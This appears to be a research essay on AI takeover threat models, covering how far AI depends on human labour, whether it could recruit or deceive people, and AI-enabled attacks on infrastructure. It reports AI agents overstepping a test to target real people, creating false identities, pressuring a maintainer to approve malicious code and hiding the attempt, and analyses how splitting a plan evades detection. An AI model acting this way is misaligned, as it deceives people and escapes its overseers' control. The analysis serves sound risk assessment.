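The model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to track how decisive coalitions change as AI systems join a group. A decisive coalition is a set of members who can settle a question if they agree. On a board of seven that decides by simple majority, any four members form one. If AI systems hold three seats, the four people can still outvote them, but only if all four agree. If AI systems hold four seats, they can settle every question by themselves if they agree, and the people can settle none without them. Replacing one person with an AI system, which may seem reasonable at the time, is enough to move the board from the first situation to the second.

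An AI could decide a great deal for a committee of seven humans by choosing which three of fifty proposals they vote on. Counting how many seats humans hold would not reveal this control over the agenda.

Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might be unable to reverse such a loss. The AI systems in charge would have to agree to give power back, and removing them from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated. People might also have lost the skills to take back control. Losing those skills would weaken much of the protection that AI's dependence on people provides. Technicians who can repair a power station only by following an AI's instructions could still refuse to work, but they could not run the station without the AI.

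The model shows how people could gradually lose control, but it doesn't estimate how likely this is or how long it would take. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a single system handles. Institutions would have to adopt AI widely before they came to depend on it, so the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would also delay gradual disempowerment. A shortage of robots would delay it much less, because people could still do the physical work.

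## How much human labour keeps AI running

An AI that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive. That reason is stronger if the AI's hardware would fail soon without them, and if it needs many of them. A data centre needs a constant supply of electricity, but it might run for years without a new chip.

### Power stations

Most data centres get their electricity from a grid. Grid operators match supply to demand, other workers deliver fuel, and line crews repair storm damage. Workers at thousands of power stations and companies do these jobs, so no small group could cut off AI everywhere, but each data centre relies on the crews in its own region.

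The Straight Dope's *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* has an older estimate from someone who had spent many months in control rooms around the world. On average, a coal plant needs an operator to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours. Some alarms are minor, such as a warning to flush the ash system, but others mean the steam is too hot or the coal is running low. If everybody left, many coal plants would probably shut themselves down within 12 to 18 hours. Nuclear plants supply about a fifth of American electricity and typically run for 500 days between refuellings, but a reactor will usually shut down if the grid around it collapses, even if it has fuel left.

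The estimate assumes that nobody answers the alarms. An AI with access to the control room's computers could answer many of them, so the power might last until the fuel ran out or something needed physical repair. Backup generators would add some time, but people have to deliver their diesel. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries might last much longer. A day or so is a reasonable guess if everyone vanished tomorrow, but an AI that had prepared could keep running for longer.

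### Cooling and repairs

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so data centres also need technicians to maintain pumps, fans and chillers. Cooling rarely fails while people maintain it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists the 678 unexpected interruptions to a Meta training job that used about 32,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. The cooling system caused only two of them.

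Broken hardware is a more frequent problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that people had to intervene significantly only three times. Keeping a job going is much easier than keeping the hardware going, because software can detect a faulty server and carry on without it, but the data centre still needs people to replace dead parts.

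*Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) gives figures for a newer Meta cluster of 1,024 racks, each with 36 trays of two GPUs. Each tray fails about once every 20,000 hours, and each rack has a rack-wide fault about once every 10,000 hours, or about 44 tray faults and two or three rack faults a day across the cluster. The average repair takes 24 hours. Software fixes some of the faults automatically, and the rest become repair tickets.

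Spare parts do not help for long if nobody installs them. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* calculates that a cluster of a million GPUs in 125,000 servers would lose about 20 servers an hour. A reserve of 480 servers would be enough if staff replaced each failed server within a day. If staff stopped replacing them, the reserve would run out in 24 hours and the cluster would then shrink, slowly at first.

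An AI could do part of the technicians' job. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied a university system with 1,168 GPUs over two and a half years. One memory error persisted for 17 days because there was no monitoring to prompt a reset. An AI could have noticed the error and probably fixed it. But staff also physically replaced GPUs that kept failing. None of the eight system-wide outages came from a GPU error. Network problems caused three, and one followed a tornado that disturbed the power supply.

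### How long the chips would last

Suppose that the power stays on, but nobody replaces any processors. If a share *r* of the working processors fails each year, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ, and half are left after

*t = ln 2 / −ln(1 − r)*

The Llama 3 figures give a rough value for *r*. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the interruptions, and faults in their memory caused another 72. That is 220 faults in about 2,400 processor-years, or 9% a year. At that rate, half the processors would still be working after about seven years.

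This rate probably overstates how often chips die, because many interruptions are errors that a restart clears. Meta's newer job also had fewer such faults. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day for every thousand servers, about 30% of them from the GPUs or their main memory. If each server holds eight GPUs, that is a yearly fault rate of about 3% per GPU.

GPUs failed at a similar rate over a much longer period in Titan, an older American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of Titan's GPUs and counts 4,220 that had at least one serious failure. This implies about 3.5% a year, though the true rate is probably higher because some of the GPUs were likely not in use the whole time.

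| Faults counted | Yearly rate | Half left if every fault were permanent |
|---|---|---|
| All tray and rack faults (Quirk and colleagues) | 1.3 per tray | 6 months |
| GPU and memory faults, Llama 3 | 9% | 7 years |
| First serious GPU failure, Titan (*SSH-Net*) | 3.5% | 20 years |
| GPU and memory faults, newer Meta job (Salpekar and colleagues) | 3% | More than 20 years |

The figures of six months and seven years or more differ mostly because the first is for whole servers and the second is for chips alone. A working GPU is useless if its tray has no power or its network switch is dead. Since software can clear some faults, an abandoned data centre with electricity would probably lose half its capacity somewhat more slowly than the first row suggests, but far sooner than its chips wore out.

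A constant failure rate is also a simplification. Hard drives, for which there is much more data, tend to fail more often as they age. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) cites a study of Google's drives in which the yearly failure rate rose from 1.7% in the first year to more than 8.6% in the third. If GPUs age the same way, the longer estimates in the table are too optimistic.

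Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* disputes the claim, common among people who think today's AI boom is unsustainable, that GPUs last three years at most. He traces the claim to an anonymous engineer quoted in an anonymous investor's post, and cites Google's statement that it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full load. He also discusses the Titan supercomputer, where cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet. After six years, more than 90% of the GPUs closest to the cold air had survived, compared with a little over 60% of those at the top of the same cage. Poor cooling could therefore shorten the chips' lives considerably, even if it did not make them fail immediately.

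Half is also an arbitrary threshold. An AI that needed only a hundredth of today's processors could run for nearly 50 years at an annual loss rate of 9%, ignoring ageing, if something moved the good parts into working servers. But the power would fail long before hardware losses mattered. Even the fastest plausible hardware decline would take months, whereas an unattended coal plant might stop within a day.

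### New chips and the machines that make them

An AI would need new chips to last for decades or to grow. Chipmaking is much more concentrated than running a grid. Shortly before Nvidia's H100 chip became widely available, an essay from the think tank CIRSD said that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make chips near the leading edge, and that only TSMC could reliably make the most advanced ones. The Irish Times' *Chipmakers facing a crisis due to shortages of engineers and technicians* (2024) notes that most of TSMC's workers are in Taiwan and most of Samsung's are in South Korea.

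Even fewer companies operate further up the supply chain. One Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only a few mines supply the high-purity quartz at the start of the chain. In *The Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng argues that a superintelligent AI could not use better designs to avoid relying on the lithography monopoly, factories that cost $20 billion to $40 billion each, or the tacit knowledge of the people who run them. He concludes that neither people nor AI could safely turn against the other.

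If ASML's staff stopped work, existing AI systems would be unaffected at first. Chip factories could keep using their current machines until they needed a part or repair that their own engineers couldn't provide. If the chip factories stopped too, AI could still run on the chips already in data centres. So the most concentrated and specialised work is also what AI could go without for longest. An AI might also use older, simpler chips, which more factories can make.

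GPUs last five to seven years, according to an essay published by the research group AI Impacts, and an AI that had killed everyone would then need replacements from a supply chain that no longer existed. The AI could test every step of production beforehand, but the essay argues that people would notice such tests much more easily than deception about an AI's goals, because a chip factory is hard to hide.

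That argument is good against a secret plan but weaker if companies automate chip factories openly, as Cotra expects. One reader also complained that the essay never seriously looks at how an AI might solve the problem, and so overlooks obvious partial solutions such as stockpiling parts.

### Living on other people's computers

An AI whose only goal is to keep running does not have to maintain any of this. It can be parasitic, running on computers that people maintain for their own reasons, rather than self-sustaining, which would require it to look after its own hardware and supply chain. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that researchers have already built a prototype program that spreads across a network and runs its own AI model on the machines it hijacks.

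A parasitic AI does not need to persuade or pay technicians, because they already repair the servers for the company's customers. It is hard to get rid of, since switching off one data centre does not stop copies elsewhere. But it depends on human labour at least as much as any other AI does. If people stopped maintaining the grid, the computers it runs on would fail along with everyone else's. It would also have to stay fairly inconspicuous, because the largest models need many expensive processors, and owners tend to notice when these are running something they didn't ask for.

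So a program that can copy itself without help has escaped its developer's control, which matters for takeover, but it is no closer to being Cotra's self-sufficient AI, which could outlive people.

### Thousands of people, or tens of millions?

In the debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agreed. They disagreed about how far that number could fall before it reached zero. Cotra asked whether it could fall to only thousands if millions of robots automated much more of the work and people did only the remaining work, as they do in almost fully automated factories.

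Lee didn't think so. He had already said that a society in which an AI directed people through earpieces would need tens of millions of people. With the robots added, he was less sure whether the number was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions, but he was confident it was more than thousands. People climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them, cut timber and work in mines. Somebody would have to be nearby to do whatever the robots could not, as at the mine in Chile. He said that if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

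Work scattered across many sites needs many people, even when each site has little to do. Suppose that the supply chain has 100,000 sites, each of which needs someone within reach day and night. Covering one post around the clock takes about five full-time workers, so the total is 500,000, even if each of them has only ten minutes of real work a day. Better robots would not reduce that number until a site could do without anyone. But an AI could reduce it by closing sites, storing more spares, or accepting that a broken machine might wait a week for a travelling repair crew. Lee's argument is therefore strongest for the economy as now laid out, while Cotra's figure of thousands of people would require a supply chain redesigned to need few workers.

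Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) reports an estimate by the novelist Charles Stross that sustaining advanced industry takes a minimum population of between 100 million and one billion, though he did not have AI in mind. The upper figure is roughly the combined population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones. For the lower figure, Stross reasoned that civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists, as quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*. Even a niche with 500 experts has to train about 20 new ones a year, which also takes teachers.

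In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2025), reaches a similar upper limit from history. In the second half of the twentieth century, the rich countries of the OECD made nearly everything a modern economy required, and their combined population did not reach a billion until 1980. He also reaches a figure of 600 million by adding 200 million people, who produce America's imports and supply those producers, to an American population of 400 million. The American figure is too high, but he wants only an upper limit. One commenter thought that with the right automation, half a million to a million people might be enough.

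These figures are probably too high for an AI's purposes. Stross and Quiggin were asking how many people it takes to maintain a modern way of life, including airlines, universities and many consumer goods, and an AI could do without much of that. It could also store expertise itself, so a niche with 500 experts might manage with fewer people who followed instructions well. The totals also include children and retired people, but an AI that planned to rely on human labour for more than a generation would need families too.

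Current employment figures do not establish how much labour AI needs to keep running. The industry body SEMI expects chipmakers to need a million more skilled workers by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis*, but that forecast assumes a fast-growing industry. An AI population that stayed at its present size could do without most of the people who build new factories and data centres.

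Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain, starting with TSMC and the power stations, and record which tasks people do and which machines do. She would then track how many people could die without affecting the AI systems. A useful map would also show where each task takes place, how long it can wait, and how long a newcomer advised by an AI would take to learn it. Some of this would be easy to test. The owner of a data centre could keep technicians out of one building for a month and see what failed. A chipmaker could give some repairs to unskilled workers who get AI advice through headsets, and compare their results with its engineers'.

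Even with such a map, the answer may not be clear. Cotra expects a period in which nobody is sure whether self-sufficient AI exists, because robots are everywhere but people still do odd jobs along the chain, and it is hard to tell which of them are irreplaceable. She thinks the number of people an AI needs matters well before it reaches zero. An AI that needed a million people would need the cooperation of something like a small country, but one that needed only a few hundred might manage with willing or coerced helpers.

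## Whether AI can get people to do its physical work

An AI that needed only a few hundred people would still have to get them to do what it wanted. Amodei suggests that it could pay them, which is now easy to try. In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for errands and other jobs that need a body. An agent can search workers' profiles and message someone directly, or post an offer and wait for applications. It pays once the worker has sent proof, such as a photo. But people can post offers too, as heise online's *Rent a human* points out, and outsiders can't easily tell which offers come from an AI.

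### Who is hiring on RentAHuman

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 job offers that were publicly visible on 20 February, about two weeks after the launch. Judging by account identifiers, which show how each account's owner connects to the site, 204 offers came through the ordinary web pages and 99 (32.7%) came from a program. Of the offers from programs, 47 used a connection designed for AI agents and 52 used a general-purpose programming key.

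The researchers call 32.7% a lower bound on automated posting, since a program can also post through a web browser. The share posted by AI agents could be lower, because a person can write a short script that posts offers. One account posted 20 offers with a median gap of 28 seconds, which is too fast for someone typing by hand but easy for a script.

To find out how many offers were abusive, two coders separately read all 303. They first marked each offer as relevant to security or not, then sorted the relevant ones into six classes. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86 on the first step and 0.81 on the second, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They discussed the 24 offers they disagreed about in the first step, and counted an offer as harmless if they still could not agree.

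| Class of abuse | Offers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and checking facts | 12 | Phone a public library and report its opening hours |
| Account fraud | 8 | Open new email accounts for $15 each |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follow an account for $1 |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Register with a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |
| Impersonation | 4 | Pose as someone else in job interviews for $60 an hour |
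| Getting round login checks | 1 | Help with one-time passcodes for $60 |

Some of these classes sound worse than the jobs in them. Seven of the twelve reconnaissance offers were for phone calls like the library example. The coders also flagged an offer for somebody to stand at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. The paper's totals are also inconsistent, with 35 offers in the six classes but 51 abusive offers in a later test of screening rules. Even the higher figure is 17% of all offers, and Mehta and Deshkumar cite research from long before AI agents could hire people that found abuse in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelance site.

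The number of applicants is more worrying. An offer to pay for new email accounts attracted 87 applications, and the one about passcodes attracted 79, although both looked suspicious. But applying takes little effort, and the researchers, who could not see private messages, cannot show that anybody did the work. By any of the paper's figures, requesters had filled fewer than 3% of the 12,049 places on offer, and 35 of the 37 offers marked as completed listed no worker. One researcher applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. More than half of the offers dated from the first five days of the data, when many people were probably just trying out the site.

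*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), a later audit from a calmer period, covers 981 listings collected on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Human coders judged that 779 were actually tasks for a worker and that 48.5% of those required some physical action. Requesters had already cancelled more than half of the 779. Only 72 were labelled as posted by an agent or bot, and these came from 20 displayed names.

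Of the listings labelled as an agent's, 75% asked for physical action, compared with 44.7% of those labelled as a person's. We would expect this if agents hired people mainly for things they cannot do themselves. But the labels are weak evidence, because in February the site had labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that used a program. YeckehZaare treats the difference only as a hypothesis to test on new data. YeckehZaare also found almost no jobs on two rival sites in May, and in August found no open listings on one and four on the other.

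### What happened when reporters applied

Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, offered his services to AI agents on RentAHuman for two days and earned nothing. No agent contacted him when he asked for $20 an hour, or when he lowered his rate to $5. He applied for a job that paid $10 for listening to a podcast and tweeting about it, and never heard back. According to Wilkins's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, an agent then accepted him almost at once to deliver flowers to Anthropic for $110, but the delivery turned out to be a publicity stunt for an AI start-up, and Rogers stopped replying. The agent sent him ten messages within a day and then wrote to his work email address. Next he tried putting up flyers for 50 cents each. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents*, he took a taxi to collect them, learned on the way that the meeting place had changed, and arrived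 to find that the flyers weren't ready.

In Hindustan Times' *I applied to work for an AI*, another reporter, Trisha Sengupta, describes applying for a job that involved telling someone what cheese tastes like. Nobody had hired her by the time she wrote the article, and she found that workers had to connect a cryptocurrency wallet to get paid.

These are only two people's experiences from the site's first month, but later figures also suggest a shortage of employers. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* reports the founder's claim that the site had 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks, or about four cents per user. Some of that revenue may have come from the workers, since the site charged $9.99 a month for a verified profile, and about 2,000 subscriptions would have covered all of it. By July the site claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts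 Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). In October, Pérez Colomé's *Hire a human* (2026) still described the site's success as symbolic.

An AI that wanted a simple errand done would therefore have plenty of applicants. The lack of jobs is weak evidence of what a determined AI could do, because today's agents mostly work for owners who have few errands to give them. But the flower delivery shows that an agent can mishandle a willing worker. The agent found one within minutes, then lost him by hiding what the job was for and later pestering him. A human manager might have noticed his reluctance after the second unanswered message.

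### Shops run by AI

Employing people for months requires more than hiring them once. Anthropic has tested something closer to this by letting its models run a business. In the first phase of *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with help from Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety. The shop was a mini-fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. As *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) describes, the model could search the web, talk to customers on the office chat system and email Andon Labs when it needed someone to restock the shelves.

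The shop lost money. Employees talked the model into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic then ran a second phase with a newer model and other changes. The shop became profitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Direct discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half after the company added a second AI agent as chief executive, though that agent had mixed results as a manager. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes that the new model, instructions, tools and roles were all introduced together, so nobody can say which change helped most.

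AI has made real progress in less than a year. It can now order stock, set prices and send requests to the people who handle the goods, at least in a small, friendly shop. But the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether an AI can recruit people, because Andon Labs wanted the experiment to run and had agreed to do the physical work before the model asked for anything. The model never had to find staff, win their trust or replace somebody who quit.

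The tungsten cubes are more relevant to this question than the profits. People who deal with an AI have their own aims, and some will cheat it if they can. An AI directing a secret project would have to notice when a helper took the money and did nothing, or sent an old photo as proof. Giving in to one persistent helper could ruin the whole project, whereas an AI running a shop loses only a few dollars when it gives in to a persistent customer.

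### Persuading strangers

An AI might not need to pay people if it were persuasive enough. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader, which typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

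The human persuaders included skilled people with good reason to do well. The best of the ordinary participants had advanced through a four-round tournament of 1,154 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead |
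|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The 43 debaters who returned for about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, still finished 4.1 points behind it. No individual beat the AI by more than chance could explain.

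The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote nearly 300 words per message in under a second, while the debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did only as well as the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and participants largely could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

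A stranger who replies instantly with 300 well-informed words is easy to recognise as a machine, so an AI posing as a human would have to slow down and would lose its lead in persuasion. It would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and it could hold thousands of conversations at once.

The fourth experiment tested whether people would act. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised average donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1).

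Recruiting someone for a crime is a very different task. The donors gave away money they had only just received, for a cause most people admire, within minutes of the conversation. They risked nothing and needed no skill. An accomplice risks prison, usually has to act days or weeks later, and can discuss the request with a friend in the meantime. The AI's effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could detect no effect on a new £1 donation about four and a half months after the conversation. An AI could keep talking to its recruits, but nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

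Averages understate the danger in one respect. A charity wants many people to give a little, but a criminal recruiter can look for the few who are desperate, angry or easily led. An AI that can talk to a million people needs only a tiny fraction of them to agree. But everyone who refuses has also heard the request and can report it.

### The maintainer who refused

An AI that deceives people doesn't have to ask them to join a crime. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4, during a safety test, got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have impaired vision. In July 2026 a much more capable model attempted a more elaborate deception without being told to deceive anyone.

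The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on hacking challenges in simulated networks. It gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs went outside the test and took 19 actions targeting real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

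In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files directly to people and tried to persuade them to run the code. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and a member of the public who doubted it opened it only inside an isolated system. AISI found no evidence of harm.

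The unusual conditions partly explain this behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The agent may also have thought that the people were part of the exercise. It is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison. But in other runs, agents behaved the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

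A maintainer is also unusually hard to fool, because checking strangers' code is part of the job and the maintainer could read what the agent wanted approved. The agent's failure is therefore encouraging about people whose work is to check things, but much less so about people who just carry out a task, such as couriers, who rarely open the parcels they deliver. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

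The agents had been active since 25 July, and the public challenge only made one of them change its story. On 28 July, AISI's own security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and AISI shut down all the runs within an hour.

### How long a plan stays secret

Under the secrecy formula from the remote-worker argument, a plan with *n* helpers stays secret with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, where *q* is each helper's chance of giving it away. The risk of exposure therefore grows quickly with the number of helpers. If *q* is 1%, the plan stays secret about 90% of the time with ten helpers, 37% with 100, and 0.004% with 1,000.

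A count of the people who could expose a plan should include everyone who learns enough to report it, whether or not they agree to help. Suppose that an AI needs five accomplices who understand what they are doing, and that one person in a hundred would agree. It would have to approach about 500 people. If each had a 1% chance of going to the police, the chance of the plan staying secret would be less than 1%. This is a serious obstacle to recruiting by mass persuasion. An AI would have good reason to look instead for people who have already shown an interest in violence, or to avoid explaining the plan at all.

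Dividing the work lowers *q*. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a scheme in which one worker creates verified accounts and another uses them in professional dealings. The two need never meet, and each sees only their own instructions. Mehta and Deshkumar did not observe anybody running this scheme, but its components were on sale separately. Suppose a plan needs 100 people and only five see anything suspicious. If those five each have a 5% chance of exposing it and the other 95 each have a 0.1% chance, the plan stays secret about 70% of the time. If all 100 saw what those five see, it would stay secret about 0.6% of the time.

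Assuming that helpers act independently can also make secrecy look harder than it is. Suppose it is equally likely that a job looks so ordinary that nobody would report it and that each worker has a 2% chance of reporting it. The average chance is still 1%, but the chance that 1,000 workers all stay quiet is now about 50%, because in half of the cases there is nothing for any of them to notice. With many helpers, secrecy depends much more on whether the jobs look innocent than on how likely the average worker is to report them.

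Investigators can compare jobs, which no single worker can do. An order for a pump, a rented garage and a night delivery may each seem normal, but the same customer buying all three may look suspicious. A plan with 100 separate jobs contains 4,950 pairs of jobs. If each pair had a one in 10,000 chance of leading an investigator to the plan, the plan would escape notice about 61% of the time. With 1,000 jobs there are nearly half a million pairs, and the chance of escaping notice is practically zero. The pairs are not really independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but splitting a plan into ever smaller jobs does give investigators more connections to find.

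Payments are the easiest way to make these connections. Every job on a site like RentAHuman leaves a record of who paid, who did the work and what proof they sent. An AI cannot inspect the result itself, so it has to ask for evidence, which the police can also use. In YeckehZaare's audit, 37.1% of tasks required a photo and 30.9% required something that identified the worker. A bank would also normally ask who owns an account that pays a hundred strangers. Cryptocurrency makes that question easier to avoid, which is one reason RentAHuman's early payment arrangements matter.

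These checks work only if somebody makes them. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, such as flagging offers that moved the conversation to a private messaging service. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 offers, with one false alarm. They would probably do worse on new offers, since the researchers wrote them after labelling these ones, and a careful poster could reword a request to get past them. But the site did not seem to be using even rules this simple. Offers that openly asked for up to 100 fraudulent accounts with shared passwords stayed up until they ran their course, although anybody could have reported them. A report stops a plan only if somebody believes it and has the power to act on it.

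The difficulty of keeping a secret would protect us least against a mass-casualty attack that needed only a handful of helpers. A takeover that relied on people to run power stations and chip factories would involve too many workers to stay hidden, so they would have to keep working even though they knew they were working for an AI. Hundreds of thousands of people have signed up to a site that advertises AI employers, which suggests that some people are willing to have a machine as a boss. But they signed up for short jobs that they could turn down, and Rogers quit his after one evening.

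## What AI can damage or control through computer networks

Anyone an AI hires or deceives might report it. An AI could rely on fewer such people by sending commands directly to equipment that computers already control, such as pumps, generators and cars. The harm it could do this way depends on what lies between the network and the equipment.

### From the office network to the equipment

A company that runs industrial equipment usually has two kinds of network. The office network carries email, invoices and files, while the operational technology network runs the equipment. Operators in a control room monitor screens and send commands to controllers, which are small industrial computers that open valves or start motors. Companies try to keep the two networks apart, but they are often connected because managers want production data and suppliers want remote access for repairs. An intruder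 in the office network may be able to use that connection to reach the controllers. Some controllers are directly on the internet, so an intruder can reach them without going through the office network.

An intruder who reaches a controller still has to know what the equipment does and which commands matter, which vary by plant. Safety systems, usually separate from the normal controls, shut equipment down if the pressure or temperature gets too high. Some protections, such as relief valves, are purely mechanical, so no command can switch them off. Operators may also notice the problem and take over by hand. Stopping a plant is much easier than wrecking it because many kinds of interference trigger the safety systems, which shut it down.

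On 23 December 2015, hackers took over control-room computers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. American government investigators estimated that 225,000 households and businesses lost power. The hackers had spent months inside the companies' networks, and they damaged some of the equipment that operators would have used to close the breakers remotely. But crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours.

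This recovery depended on breakers that people could still operate by hand and on crews who knew how. A more automated grid might have fewer of both. The companies' control systems took much longer to restore than the power supply, and were still not working normally two months later.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, hackers opened a valve at a Norwegian dam for about four hours, but no one was hurt. A more serious attack in July 2026 shut down a British power plant for four days. ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant* reports that the site is a small gas generator and that the attack has been linked to the Iranian government. The attack had no noticeable effect on Britain's power supply, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). A government source quoted in Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power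 plant for four days* called the site "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity".

Around the same time, hackers attacked dozens of American water and wastewater sites by targeting controllers exposed to the internet. Several water companies could no longer monitor their equipment. Some sites flooded or lost pressure, and some authorities told residents to boil their water. Published counts of the affected states range from seven to more than a dozen. Nobody has publicly attributed the British or American attacks to AI, as Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) points out.

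Hackers have also targeted refrigeration. Some British meat suppliers found their fridges had heated up overnight after hackers attacked software that supermarkets use across Europe, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). In France, hackers manipulated supermarket refrigeration to spoil food and start fires, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Neither outlet mentions any role for AI in these attacks.

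In an attack on Mexican government organisations, including a water utility, the attackers used commercial AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to map the networks. The AI identified a management interface at the utility as a possible route to the operational technology, but there is no evidence that the attackers reached the controls. The industrial-security company Dragos found that the AI reduced the time and expertise the attackers needed but did not produce any new way of breaking in.

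According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster, more persistently and at lower cost. In November, an attack on the government department that pays pensions and benefits forced some of its services offline, though payments continued. The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, but investigators have not yet confirmed this. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that AI-powered malware will be used in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028.

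Hackers can therefore already shut down small plants, with no known help from AI. So far, AI has mainly made attacks cheaper and faster, which could let one group attack many more sites. None of the attacks on physical infrastructure caused anything close to mass casualties.

### What simulated networks measure

Britain's AISI tests how far models can get without human help on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a series of obstacles between a starting point and a goal. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step range called The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

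AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview could not finish the range in April because it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so its failure showed little about how it would handle industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model finished both ranges in May.

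AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first try, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI published the result on 1 December.

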